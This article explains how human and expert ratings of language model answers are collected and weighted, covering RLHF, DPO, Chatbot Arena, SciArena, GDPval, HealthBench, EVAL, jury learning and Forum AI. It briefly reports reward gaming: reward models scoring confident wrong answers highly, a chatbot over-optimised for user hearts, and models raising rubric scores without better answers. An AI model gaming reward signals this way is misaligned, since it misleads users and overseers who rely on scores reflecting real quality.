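# Expert panels for rating language model outputs: who counts as a trusted evaluator and how ratings are weighted

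## How human ratings are collected and used in training

An expert panel for rating language model outputs is a standing group of people who know a subject such as medicine or law well, and whose judgements of a model's answers developers use to train or test it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, already depend on human judgement for both. Developers first train a model to predict text, which makes it fluent but also teaches it the false and harmful patterns in that text. They then ask people which of its answers they prefer and train it to give more answers like those. Most of these people are ordinary users of the product or crowdworkers hired through general labour platforms without proof that they know the subject of an answer. Developers usually give each person's judgement equal weight.

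A rater is anyone who judges a model's output, and an expert is a rater chosen for knowledge of the subject. A trusted evaluator is a rater whose judgements are given more influence than other people's after some check, and a weight is the number that expresses this influence. How ordinary ratings are collected and used in training determines where a weight could be applied and what it would change.

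### From one choice to a changed model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, the answer a rater preferred and the answer the rater rejected. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a common blood-pressure drug, and the model produces two answers. Answer A is warm and well organised, and says the combination is fine. Answer B is shorter and warns that ibuprofen can blunt the drug's effect and strain the kidneys. A rater who knows no pharmacology picks A, so the pair records A as the preferred answer and B as the rejected one.

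Developers usually use such pairs to change a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps: people rank outputs; the developer combines the rankings if several people judged the same item; the developer uses the rankings to train a reward model, which can score any new answer; and the developer retrains the language model using those scores.

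A reward model is itself a neural network, often a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced so that it puts out a single number. Raters, however, supply choices and no numbers. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to prompt $x$ the scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ is

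$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and the formula gives a 69% chance that a rater picks A.

Training then compares this prediction with the rater's choice. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. Our rater picked A, so the loss is $-\ln 0.69$, about 0.37. If a pharmacist had picked B, the loss would have been $-\ln 0.31$, about 1.17. The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. After training on tens of thousands of pairs, the reward model can score answers that nobody has rated.

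In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model changes from its starting version, because a reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on.

No step in this chain checks whether ibuprofen is safe. The reward model learns what raters choose, so if they tend to choose confident, tidy answers, it will score confidence and tidiness highly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a reward model at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It scored a detailed account of US presidential elections, with wrong figures for the Electoral College, much higher than an answer that admitted ignorance.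 Researchers had written both answers by hand, and the reward model had been trained only on machine-written ones, so the raters' choices may not have caused this result. But the paper also reports that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work, which are about the easiest falsehoods to catch.

### Where a weight would enter

Write $y_i^{+}$ for the answer that the rater preferred in comparison $i$, $y_i^{-}$ for the other one, and $k(i)$ for the rater who made the choice. A loss that gives each rater $k$ a weight $w_k$ is

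$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\sum_{i} w_{k(i)}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{k(i)} \, \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big).$$

A weight of 3 has the same effect as entering that rater's comparisons three times, and a weight of 0 removes them. With every weight at 1, the formula becomes a plain average over comparisons, which is what the best-known published pipelines use. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, and its reward-model loss has no term for who did the rating. Bai and colleagues say they treat all comparisons as "binary and of equal weight". Their interface let crowdworkers record how strong a preference was, but the researchers used that only to discard the weakest ones.

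Changing how ratings are weighted can change which answer a reward model prefers. Suppose ten crowdworkers compare the two ibuprofen answers and pick A, while one pharmacist picks B. If no other data bore on this pair, a reward model trained with equal weights would settle on a probability of 10/11, or 91%, that A is better. If the pharmacist's rating instead had a weight of $w$, the probability would be $10/(10+w)$. The two answers would be tied at a weight of 10, and B would be ahead at any higher weight. The formula doesn't specify what weight the pharmacist should have or how to determine it.

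*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but computes an answer's reward from how much more probable the answer is under the model being trained than under a frozen reference copy.

A rater's weight could multiply each term of the DPO loss in the same way. DPO already gives a pair more weight in each update the more wrongly the model currently orders its two answers, and Rafailov and colleagues found that models could degenerate without this weighting. But this built-in weight depends on the model's error, so it would be the same whether the rater was a pharmacist or someone clicking at random. DPO is now common, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with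 simpler implementation and steadier training.

### Hired labellers

The two documented procedures that later work cites most often both date from 2022, and they differ mainly in whom they let in.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model answers, and the researchers checked how often these labels agreed with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The test did not assess subject knowledge. The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement and a grade of 6, but described their final choice as subjective. Those selected ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, following written instructions, and the researchers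 settled hard cases in a chat room. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, about half had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification and none had a doctorate.

Labellers screened for agreement with the researchers gave the same judgement as one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group from the same vendors who had taken no screening test. Ouyang and colleagues also split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on, so within this pool it mattered little whose choices the models were trained on. That is reassuring about generalists from two vendors, but it doesn't show whether a cardiologist would have chosen the same answers.

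Anthropic filtered its raters far less. Bai and colleagues invited US-based workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to chat with a model and pick the better of two replies at each turn. In a separate task, the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers looked closely only at the most prolific workers and judged them by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, conjecturing that people who write well also judge well. They did not filter on label quality, and when they later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers', the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, a rate the researchers called poor. They bet that, for the same effort, diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully vetted set. They also hired workers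 through Upwork, with similarly light vetting.

A rating can serve as an extension of the developers' judgement, evidence about a fact, or an exercise of authority on the public's behalf. Coyne interprets the ratings in InstructGPT as an extension of the developers' judgement and those in Anthropic's procedure as evidence about a fact. Neither project chose its raters by their knowledge of the subject.

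### Votes and reactions from the public

Public voting sites don't hire raters. On Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023 and later renamed LMArena, anyone can enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models, and pick the better one, declare a tie or mark both as bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024 (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024), and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports more than 3 million votes by spring 2025. The site uses the votes to rank finished models, fitting one Bradley-Terry score per model rather than one per answer.

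The Arena calculation weights each vote in inverse proportion to how often the site shows that pair of models, so that frequently shown pairs do not dominate the ranking. The weight depends on the pair and ignores who voted. Chiang and colleagues come closest to assessing voters with a statistical test that flags an internet address if its votes look unlike earlier votes on the same pairs. The test could catch someone voting maliciously, but it could not identify voters with expertise in a subject such as chemistry.

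Arena's creators chose comparisons over scores because thousands of strangers will not share a grading standard. Later evidence suggests that voters' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average level of 17.1%. The share also rose among votes from the same internet address, an imperfect way to identify a single voter. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Voters' judgements of which model was better therefore remained stable even as their standard for an acceptable answer changed. Any panel that asks its members for marks out of ten has the same problem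 unless it keeps re-rating some fixed reference answers, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

Users also give feedback inside the products. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT shows a user two answers and asks which is better. More often, the feedback is a thumbs-up or an emoji on a single answer. Users either approve the answer or leave no response, and they don't compare it with another.

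Meta has published the fullest account of training on user reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that predicts whether a user will put a heart on a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. They combined this model with separate helpfulness and safety models trained on annotators' comparisons. The helpfulness and safety models had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 throughout, and the heart model had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At 0.3, hearts rose by 28% in a live test, but helpfulness scores fell. Optimizing too strongly for hearts led the chatbot to sign off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

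The weights in that experiment come nearer than anything in the 2022 pipelines to saying whose judgement counts for how much, since one reward model speaks for users and the other two for paid annotators. But they apply to whole groups, and within a group everyone is equal. (Han and colleagues call their annotators "expert", by which they mean trained on written guidelines. They make no claim about subject knowledge.)

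A second Meta team relied mainly on trained annotators rather than user signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the models behind the social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from Bradley-Terry models trained on the annotators' choices. The team found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering, and in the end used predictions of two signals, a thumbs-up and whether the user carried on chatting, only to help select training examples.

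### Rubrics and LLM judges

Nie and colleagues show that a large product still used the 2022 recipe in 2025, with DPO added alongside reinforcement learning. The bigger change since 2022 is that language models now do much of the rating. A model used this way, called an LLM judge, receives a prompt and one or two answers and returns a verdict. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes using GPT-4 as a judge on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended test questions, as a scalable substitute for human preferences, which would cost far more to collect. In training, this substitution is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Coyne calls it a major new trend and notes that early studies found it cheaper than human rating and about as good or better on benchmarks.

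*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a short prompt for a model acting as judge. The prompt describes the model as an expert rater of harmful responses, lists a few questions to consider, and asks for a yes or a no. The word "expert" here is an instruction to the model and doesn't mean that anyone has checked its credentials.

A rubric gives the judge more guidance by listing written criteria, often with points. For the ibuprofen question, it might give five points for naming the interaction, three for advising a call to a pharmacist, and minus five for calling the combination safe. The judge marks each criterion, and the total can serve as the reward. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) was an early step toward rubrics. It kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a model to judge the harmlessness of answers against a short list of written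 principles.

A person who labels pairs influences training one comparison at a time, but a person who writes a rubric line influences every answer that the judge marks against it. This influence doesn't appear in any rater weight in the loss. If a hospital doctor writes the criteria for a question about ibuprofen, the doctor's judgement, including any mistake in the criteria, affects the score of every answer to that question, however many crowdworkers rate other things.

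It is hard for outsiders to tell how widely the large developers have moved to rubrics and judges, or whether any of them now weights individual raters. Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues (2025) observe in *The future of open human feedback* that the leading laboratories collect most of this feedback and keep it private. The claim that every weight is 1 is therefore based on the pipelines that companies have chosen to publish.

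### Equal weights, unequal influence

Even in those pipelines, a weight of 1 for everybody does not give everybody the same say. A rater's share of the terms in the loss is

$$s_k = \frac{w_k n_k}{\sum_j w_j n_j},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of comparisons that rater $k$ supplied. Someone who supplies 5,000 of 50,000 comparisons supplies a tenth of the loss. A specialist who finds time for 100 supplies a fifth of one percent, and would need a weight of about 55 to match that tenth.

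Raters usually contribute very unequal amounts of data. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data that Bai and colleagues first examined, or 4% each on average. Chiang and colleagues list 143 raters for Anthropic's published dataset. If both figures describe the same pool, the remaining 120 or so contributed about a sixth of one percent each, and a typical prolific worker had about 25 times the influence of a typical occasional one. Nobody chose that ratio; it depended on who had the time and liked the pay. Arena is at the opposite extreme, with fewer than three votes per user on average.

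Excluding evaluators also affects weighting, because it gives their ratings a weight of zero. This applies to applicants who fail OpenAI's screening test and crowdworkers whom Anthropic bans for careless work. The InstructGPT screening test measured agreement with the researchers, so applicants who knew more than the researchers about a topic, and ranked outputs accordingly, lost marks.

Developers also choose which judgements to keep. OpenAI dropped ties, and Anthropic dropped weak preferences, which may well include those of careful people who saw merit in both answers. Meta's annotation pipeline filters out pairs whose answers differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model does not simply learn to score long replies higher. Ouyang and colleagues also divide each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, so that a ranking of nine answers, which yields 36 pairs, counts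 no more than a ranking of four, which yields 6. These are all sensible engineering choices, but they also affect how much influence each judgement has. A proposal to weight experts more heavily therefore adds an explicit weight on top of these unstated ones.

### Measuring agreement between raters

Evidence about raters usually comes as a measure of how far they agree, and raw percentages flatter them. Two people who choose between A and B by tossing coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, for two raters who sort items into categories, corrects for this:

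$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. Say two raters judge 100 pairs. Both pick A on 50 and both pick B on 20, so $p_o = 0.70$. The first rater picked A 60 times and the second 70 times, so $p_e = 0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.54$. Kappa is then $(0.70 - 0.54)/(1 - 0.54)$, or about 0.35. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

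If each answer in a pair was equally likely to be picked, and ties are ignored, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers in 2022 corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.45, and Anthropic's 63% from the same year to about 0.26.

Kappa measures agreement between raters, not whether they are right. If two raters both wrongly believe that ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure drugs, they will agree on that question, and adding an expert who disagrees will lower the score.

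Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond chance among any number of raters, on scales as well as categories. It works even when not everyone rated everything, which suits panels, whose members rarely all see the same items. It is $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. On a scale from 1 to 7, the usual choice is the squared difference, so a 6 against a 7 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 7 counts as 36.

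The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in numerical scores comes from real differences between the answers. Suppose the variance between answers is 2.0, the variance between lenient and strict raters is 0.5, and the remaining noise is 1.5. For a single rater, the correlation is $2.0/(2.0 + 0.5 + 1.5) = 0.50$. For the average of four raters, rater variance and noise shrink to a quarter, and the correlation rises to $2.0/2.5 = 0.80$. Some studies leave out the variance between raters, on the grounds that strictness does no harm if a rater still ranks the answers correctly. This raises the single-rater figure to 0.57. Since the same ratings can yield such different values, a reported correlation means little unless the reader knows which version the study used.

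## Proposals for giving validated experts more say

In most proposals for giving experts more say, the organisers admit only people who pass some check and count each person's judgement once. In the weighted loss, this gives experts a weight of 1 and the public a weight of 0. Jury learning, a method published in 2022, is an exception because its user decides what share of a verdict each person or group should have. HealthBench, a medical test from OpenAI, also uses numerical weights, but doctors assign them to the criteria for a good answer rather than to one another.

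The designs also differ in how they use the judgements. SciArena, GDPval and HealthBench use them to test finished models. This doesn't change the models directly, although developers may train their models to score higher. EVAL, a gastroenterology project, trained a reward model on specialists' marks, and jury learning trains a classifier. The company Forum AI offers both tests and training data.

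### Published researchers with equal votes

SciArena was a website where researchers compared two models' answers to questions about scientific literature (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, *SciArena*, 2025). It adapted the Chatbot Arena design to questions that most people could not judge, such as what the current challenges are in characterising large RNA molecules. When a researcher asked a question, software retrieved 30 relevant passages from papers, and two randomly chosen models each wrote an answer with citations. A further step converted both answers to plain text with one citation style, so that formatting would not sway the vote. The researcher then voted, with the same options as on Chatbot Arena.

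For the first leaderboard, the team limited voting to 102 researchers from natural science, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Each had at least two peer-reviewed publications, had used AI literature tools, and had completed a one-hour training session with a member of the team. Together they cast 13,204 votes, an average of 129 each.

The leaderboard came from a Bradley-Terry model that gave every vote equal weight. A vote from a professor with 200 papers counted the same as one from a doctoral student with two, and either could gain influence only by voting more often. The weight also didn't depend on whether the voter knew the subject of the question. This probably mattered little, since researchers asked their own questions.

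To check the votes, the team drew 100 questions from each of the four disciplines and asked a second researcher with a similar background to judge the same two answers. The two researchers gave the same verdict 82% of the time, ranging from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare. Researchers who judged their own examples again after at least two weeks repeated their verdict 94% of the time. They therefore disagreed with each other about three times as often as with their own earlier verdicts, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from lasting differences in judgement rather than carelessness.

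Zhao and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.76 between researchers and 0.91 for repeated verdicts. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, such as when one verdict is a tie and the other is a win. If the sampled verdicts divided in the same proportions as the full set of votes, the unweighted kappa for 82% agreement would be about 0.68.

There is also some evidence that SciArena's voters read the citations. Zhao and colleagues added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model, where a positive coefficient means that a feature attracts votes. Citations that supported the answer had a coefficient of 0.155, and irrelevant or contradictory ones had −0.154. On Search Arena, an open voting site for models that search the web, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27, so voters there rewarded citations whether or not they supported the claim. The comparison is only suggestive, because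 the two sites also had different questions and answer formats, and on SciArena a language model decided which citations were relevant.

The site later opened to the public. In the version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Zhao and colleagues report over 19,000 votes and 44 models, up from 23. Public voters had to consent to data collection and pass a check for anomalous voting, but the original paper lists no publication requirement for them. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which helped build SciArena, retired the site on July 15, 2026. Ai2's project page, *SciArena* (2025), which it updated at the time, lists 3,919 votes from 1,693 users without explaining why this total is so much lower than the earlier ones. These users averaged 2.3 votes each, which makes them look more like visitors to Chatbot Arena than members of the original panel.

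They also left 985 written explanations of their votes. Citation quality came up in 23.4% of them and factual accuracy in only 5.0%, though checking whether a cited paper exists also checks accuracy.

Medicine has smaller panels of the same kind. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* describes a board of medical experts who also know clinical AI, including a professor with 25 years of clinical experience. It justifies using doctors partly by citing a comparison in which medical professionals answered 82.3% of questions correctly, compared with 64.3% for Claude 3 and 55.8% for GPT-4. Both models are several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence that doctors still know more than the models they grade.

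### Professionals comparing finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a second OpenAI test, has professionals compare a model's work with that of someone in their own occupation. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers' briefs and engineers' drawings. Professionals based each task on work they had produced, and a task took an expert seven hours on average.

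OpenAI screened these experts much more closely than it had screened the labellers for InstructGPT in 2022. The experts needed at least four years' experience in their occupation (they averaged 14) and a record of recognition and promotion. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

Other experts from the relevant occupation graded the work on the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly. Each expert received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the pieces and explained the ranking in writing. A comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders assessed each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. At an hour each, those comparisons take about 2,000 hours of expert time.

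GDPval gives equal weight to every comparison by an admitted expert. The choice of tasks also determines how much influence each occupation's experts have. The public set has five tasks per occupation, so each occupation accounts for 1/44 of the overall result, regardless of how many people work in it or how much harm mistakes in it could do.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested in 2025, produced work that graders judged as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, and a model that OpenAI trained to imitate them agreed with them 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues offer this model as a cheaper substitute but still recommend human experts.

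The grading was less blind than intended. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who recognised a model could have let their opinion of the company behind it affect the ranking, and checking graders' professional experience does not prevent this.

### Doctors writing the marking scheme

In HealthBench, doctors mainly write the criteria that a language model uses to grade other models' answers. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that HealthBench involved 262 physicians across 60 countries and has 5,000 health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a rival test, the physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then decides which criteria an answer meets.

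Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of models that learn to raise their rubric scores without improving their answers, sets out how the points combine. If criterion $j$ is worth $p_j$ points, and $m_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one conversation is

$$S = \frac{\sum_j p_j\, m_j}{\sum_{j:\,p_j>0} p_j}.$$

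The overall result is the average over conversations.

The ibuprofen rubric from earlier has 8 positive points, five for naming the interaction and three for advising the user to call a pharmacist. Answer B only names the interaction, so it scores 5/8, or about 0.63. Answer A loses five points for calling the combination safe. If it also advised the user to call a pharmacist, it would score (3 − 5)/8, or −0.25.

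Suppose the doctor who wrote the rubric had given the pharmacist's call 10 points instead of 3. The positive points would add up to 15. Answer B would score 5/15 and answer A would score (10 − 5)/15, so the correct answer and the dangerous one would tie at 0.33, even though the grader's verdict on every criterion would be the same as before.

In HealthBench, rubric points set how much each consideration counts, and there is no separate weight for how far to trust each doctor. The scoring formula divides by the total positive points in each conversation's rubric, so a doctor who gives points generously gains no extra influence over the test as a whole. A doctor's influence depends on how many conversations they wrote rubrics for. A doctor who wrote them for 50 of the 5,000 conversations would determine the criteria for 1% of the final score.

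*GAPS* (2025), which introduces another medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench because people assign the points by hand and give no transparent reason for ranking one element above another. It instead generates rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines. That would make the criteria easier to trace to evidence, but it moves authority from the 262 physicians to the committees that write the guidelines. Guidelines also don't cover every question a patient might ask.

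ClinConsensus addresses a different weakness, which is that points on one criterion can make up for failure on another. It has 2,500 Chinese clinical cases with 30 criteria each. An answer that meets too few criteria gets no credit, and physicians helped set the threshold at 10. This stops an answer from earning credit for a handful of easy points. The threshold alone would not stop an answer from earning credit if it met 12 criteria but missed the most important one.

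HealthBench also has a separate set of physician labels for checking the automated grader. Physicians supplied 60,896 labels for 29,511 pairs of a model answer and a criterion, or about two per pair, using 34 criteria that physicians had agreed on. Graders are scored by balanced F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising criteria that an answer meets and those it misses. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites scores of 0.65 for the average physician and 0.71 for GPT-4.1, and reports its own score of 0.62 for the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

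GPT-4.1 matched physicians' labels slightly better than the average physician did, which is a fair argument for letting it grade answers. This check doesn't show that the points assigned to each criterion are right, because the physicians recorded only whether an answer met the criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) notes that no physician judged the same case twice. Unlike SciArena's team, researchers therefore can't tell how much of the disagreement would persist if the same physicians judged the cases again.

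OpenAI published HealthBench as a test, but if a developer used such scores as a training reward, an error in the points would affect the model's behaviour as well as its score.

### Senior specialists as the standard for others

The EVAL project ranks experts by seniority. Giuffrè, You and colleagues (2025), in *Expert of Experts Verification and Alignment (EVAL) Framework*, studied answers about upper gastrointestinal bleeding, such as a bleeding stomach ulcer. They relied on five senior authors on the clinical guidelines for the condition, from North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, whom they called "expert-of-experts". They argued that pooling the views of ordinary board-certified doctors is slow, gives inconsistent results and may miss the best specialised knowledge.

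These five helped write 13 questions, one of which asks at what haemoglobin level a patient should receive a transfusion. Each then answered every question independently in free text. Their 65 answers became the standard for ranking models.

A program called ColBERT did the ranking. It represents each word of a text as a list of numbers that captures its meaning in context, and it compares two texts word by word. The team tuned it to place an expert's answer close to the matching passage in a guideline and further from a slightly irrelevant one. A model's score was its average similarity to the experts' answers, which can be written for one question as

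$$S = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \mathrm{sim}(a, e_k),$$

where $a$ is the model's answer and $e_k$ is the answer from expert $k$. Each senior expert has an implied weight of one fifth, and every other doctor has a weight of 0.

The team used this method to rank 27 combinations of models and set-ups, and compared the ranking with one based on accuracy. To measure accuracy, two other gastroenterologists graded the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and a third settled disagreements. On the 13 questions, the rank correlation between similarity and graded accuracy was 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order.

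That figure is partly circular because the graders checked answers against the five experts' own guidelines and answers, and those experts are co-authors of the study. It shows that the program can reproduce their standard cheaply. Better evidence that the standard is sound comes from 40 multiple-choice exam questions with fixed answers, where the correlation was 0.86. Similarity is still a risky measure for a single answer, because one that copied an expert's wording but gave the wrong haemoglobin level might score well.

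EVAL also trained a reward model, which the senior experts influenced only indirectly. Four medical experts marked thousands of answers as accurate or inaccurate, and a majority vote settled disagreements, with each grader's vote counting equally. The reward model learned from 7,150 of these answers to estimate the probability that a new answer is accurate. The training data had no preference pairs, so the Bradley-Terry formula was not needed. On 1,430 answers from a different language model, the reward model gave the same label as the human graders 81.8% of the time.

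The team used these scores to filter answers rather than to retrain the language model. In this method, called rejection sampling, the language model writes five answers to a question and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. With GPT-4 and access to the guidelines, accuracy across all settings rose from 51.1% to 55.9%. Most of this gain came at high temperatures, which make a model's wording more random and are unsuitable for a hospital. Accuracy rose from 12.1% to 24.0% at temperatures above 1.6, but only from 88.0% to 89.0% at temperatures below 1.2.

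### Choosing a jury

Jury learning lets a developer state openly whose judgement should count and by how much. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built it to detect toxic online comments. They objected to the usual practice of taking a majority vote among annotators, because it decides in favour of the largest group without anyone having chosen that result. The method works in four steps:

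1. The developer starts with a set of individual ratings and some information about each rater. Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280.
2. A neural network learns to predict how each of these people would rate a comment that none of them has seen. It uses the text, the person's identity and the groups the person belongs to, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like.
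3. The developer fills the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by describing who should sit in each. A seat can go to anyone in a group or to a named individual.
4. The software draws raters at random who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many different draws and takes the median of the averages as the verdict.

If group $k$ has $p_k$ of the $n$ seats, and its members' predicted rating is $s_k$, the jury's average is

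$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k p_k s_k.$$

A group's weight is its share of the seats, $p_k/n$. For example, a jury might rate how dangerous a medical answer is on the same scale and flag anything above 1. Nine seats go to members of the public, whose predicted rating of answer A is 0.5, and three go to pharmacists, whose predicted rating is 2.0. The average is (9 × 0.5 + 3 × 2.0)/12, or 0.88, so the answer passes. With seven members of the public and five pharmacists, the average is 1.13, and the jury flags the answer. Gordon and colleagues' software can search for the smallest change in seats that would reverse a verdict, which shows a developer how much the verdict depends on the choice of jury.

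The jury's makeup can also change with the subject. In Gordon and colleagues' main example, a post about women's issues brings more women onto the jury. A developer could similarly give pharmacists more seats on questions about drugs. Gordon and colleagues also mention doctors with particular training as possible jurors for disputed scans. This would require original ratings from enough people with the relevant qualification, and a record of who holds it.

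No juror reads the item being judged, so the method depends on good predictions. The network's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for everybody. A version given people's groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so the full network's predictions reflected individual differences beyond demographics. Taking the median protects the verdict from bad predictions about a few jurors, but it helps much less if the predictions for most jurors are wrong in the same direction.

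Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the pool behind the original ratings. Using the juries changed 14% of the classifications, which is a large effect for a change in weights alone. But whether a comment is toxic depends partly on whose standards apply, so the 14% doesn't measure an improvement in accuracy.

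Jury learning does not test whether the people with the most seats judge well. This matters more for a question that has a correct answer, such as the ibuprofen one. If a developer gave six seats to pharmacists who were confident but mistaken, the software would predict their mistakes. The developer could also use a jury's verdict as the reward in RLHF, although Gordon and colleagues tried the method only on toxicity.

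### Public figures on contested subjects

No exam or guideline settles who is right on some questions, such as how to describe a war or an election. Forum AI, a New York company that Campbell Brown founded around the end of 2024, recruits well-known people to set standards for answers to such questions. Brown is a former television journalist who ran news partnerships at Meta. Blasting News' *Campbell Brown e Forum AI* (May 2026) names five of the company's experts: the historian Niall Ferguson, the journalist Fareed Zakaria, the former US secretary of state Antony Blinken, the former House speaker Kevin McCarthy and the former White House cybersecurity official Anne Neuberger.

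Forum AI's *When AI Needs Judgment, Not Just Data* argues that hiring thousands of contract workers is fine for technical tasks but not for subjective ones. A graduate student paid to label political content, it says, will see things differently from a journalist who has covered wars on several continents. The company therefore wants small networks of people whose judgement both their colleagues and society at large trust. Fame and professional standing serve as the credentials here, as publication count did for SciArena, though whether either predicts good judgement is a separate question.

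These experts have little time to rate answers one by one. According to Blasting News, they define benchmarks that LLM judges then apply to large numbers of answers. Forum AI says its judges are "expert-in-the-loop" systems that mirror expert annotation, and that it developed them with leading experts and institutions such as Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. It also sells targeted training data, so its experts' views may affect a model's training as well as its test results.

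Brown reports that this work has found left-leaning political bias in popular models, as well as missing context and inappropriate citations of Chinese Communist Party material. These findings come from the company itself, which sells a service to fix such problems. Its central accuracy claim, that its judges have reached 90% agreement with human experts, is also self-reported.

The 90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing which experts it refers to. If a judge gives the same verdict as Blinken on 90% of answers and the same verdict as McCarthy on 90%, the two men must agree with each other on at least 80%. That is more than the 71% agreement OpenAI found among professionals grading work in their own occupation. Two politicians from opposing parties might agree that often if most of the questions were uncontroversial, or if they were marking narrow points such as whether an answer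 cites a suitable source. Alternatively, the company may measure agreement with a consensus the experts reached beforehand, or with one expert per subject.

Each of these possibilities weights the experts differently. A consensus gives every member some influence over the standard but may drop the points on which they disagree. Assigning one expert to each subject gives that person a weight of 1 on the subject and everybody else 0. In its account of its method, Forum AI doesn't specify how it combines conflicting judgements or mention a numerical weight for any of its experts.

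## Who should count as a trusted evaluator

A pharmacist's rating deserves extra weight only if knowledge of pharmacology is relevant to what the developer wants to learn from the rating. Developers seldom say what they want to learn. Coyne argues that each of the three roles a rating can play requires different raters and different ways of checking them.

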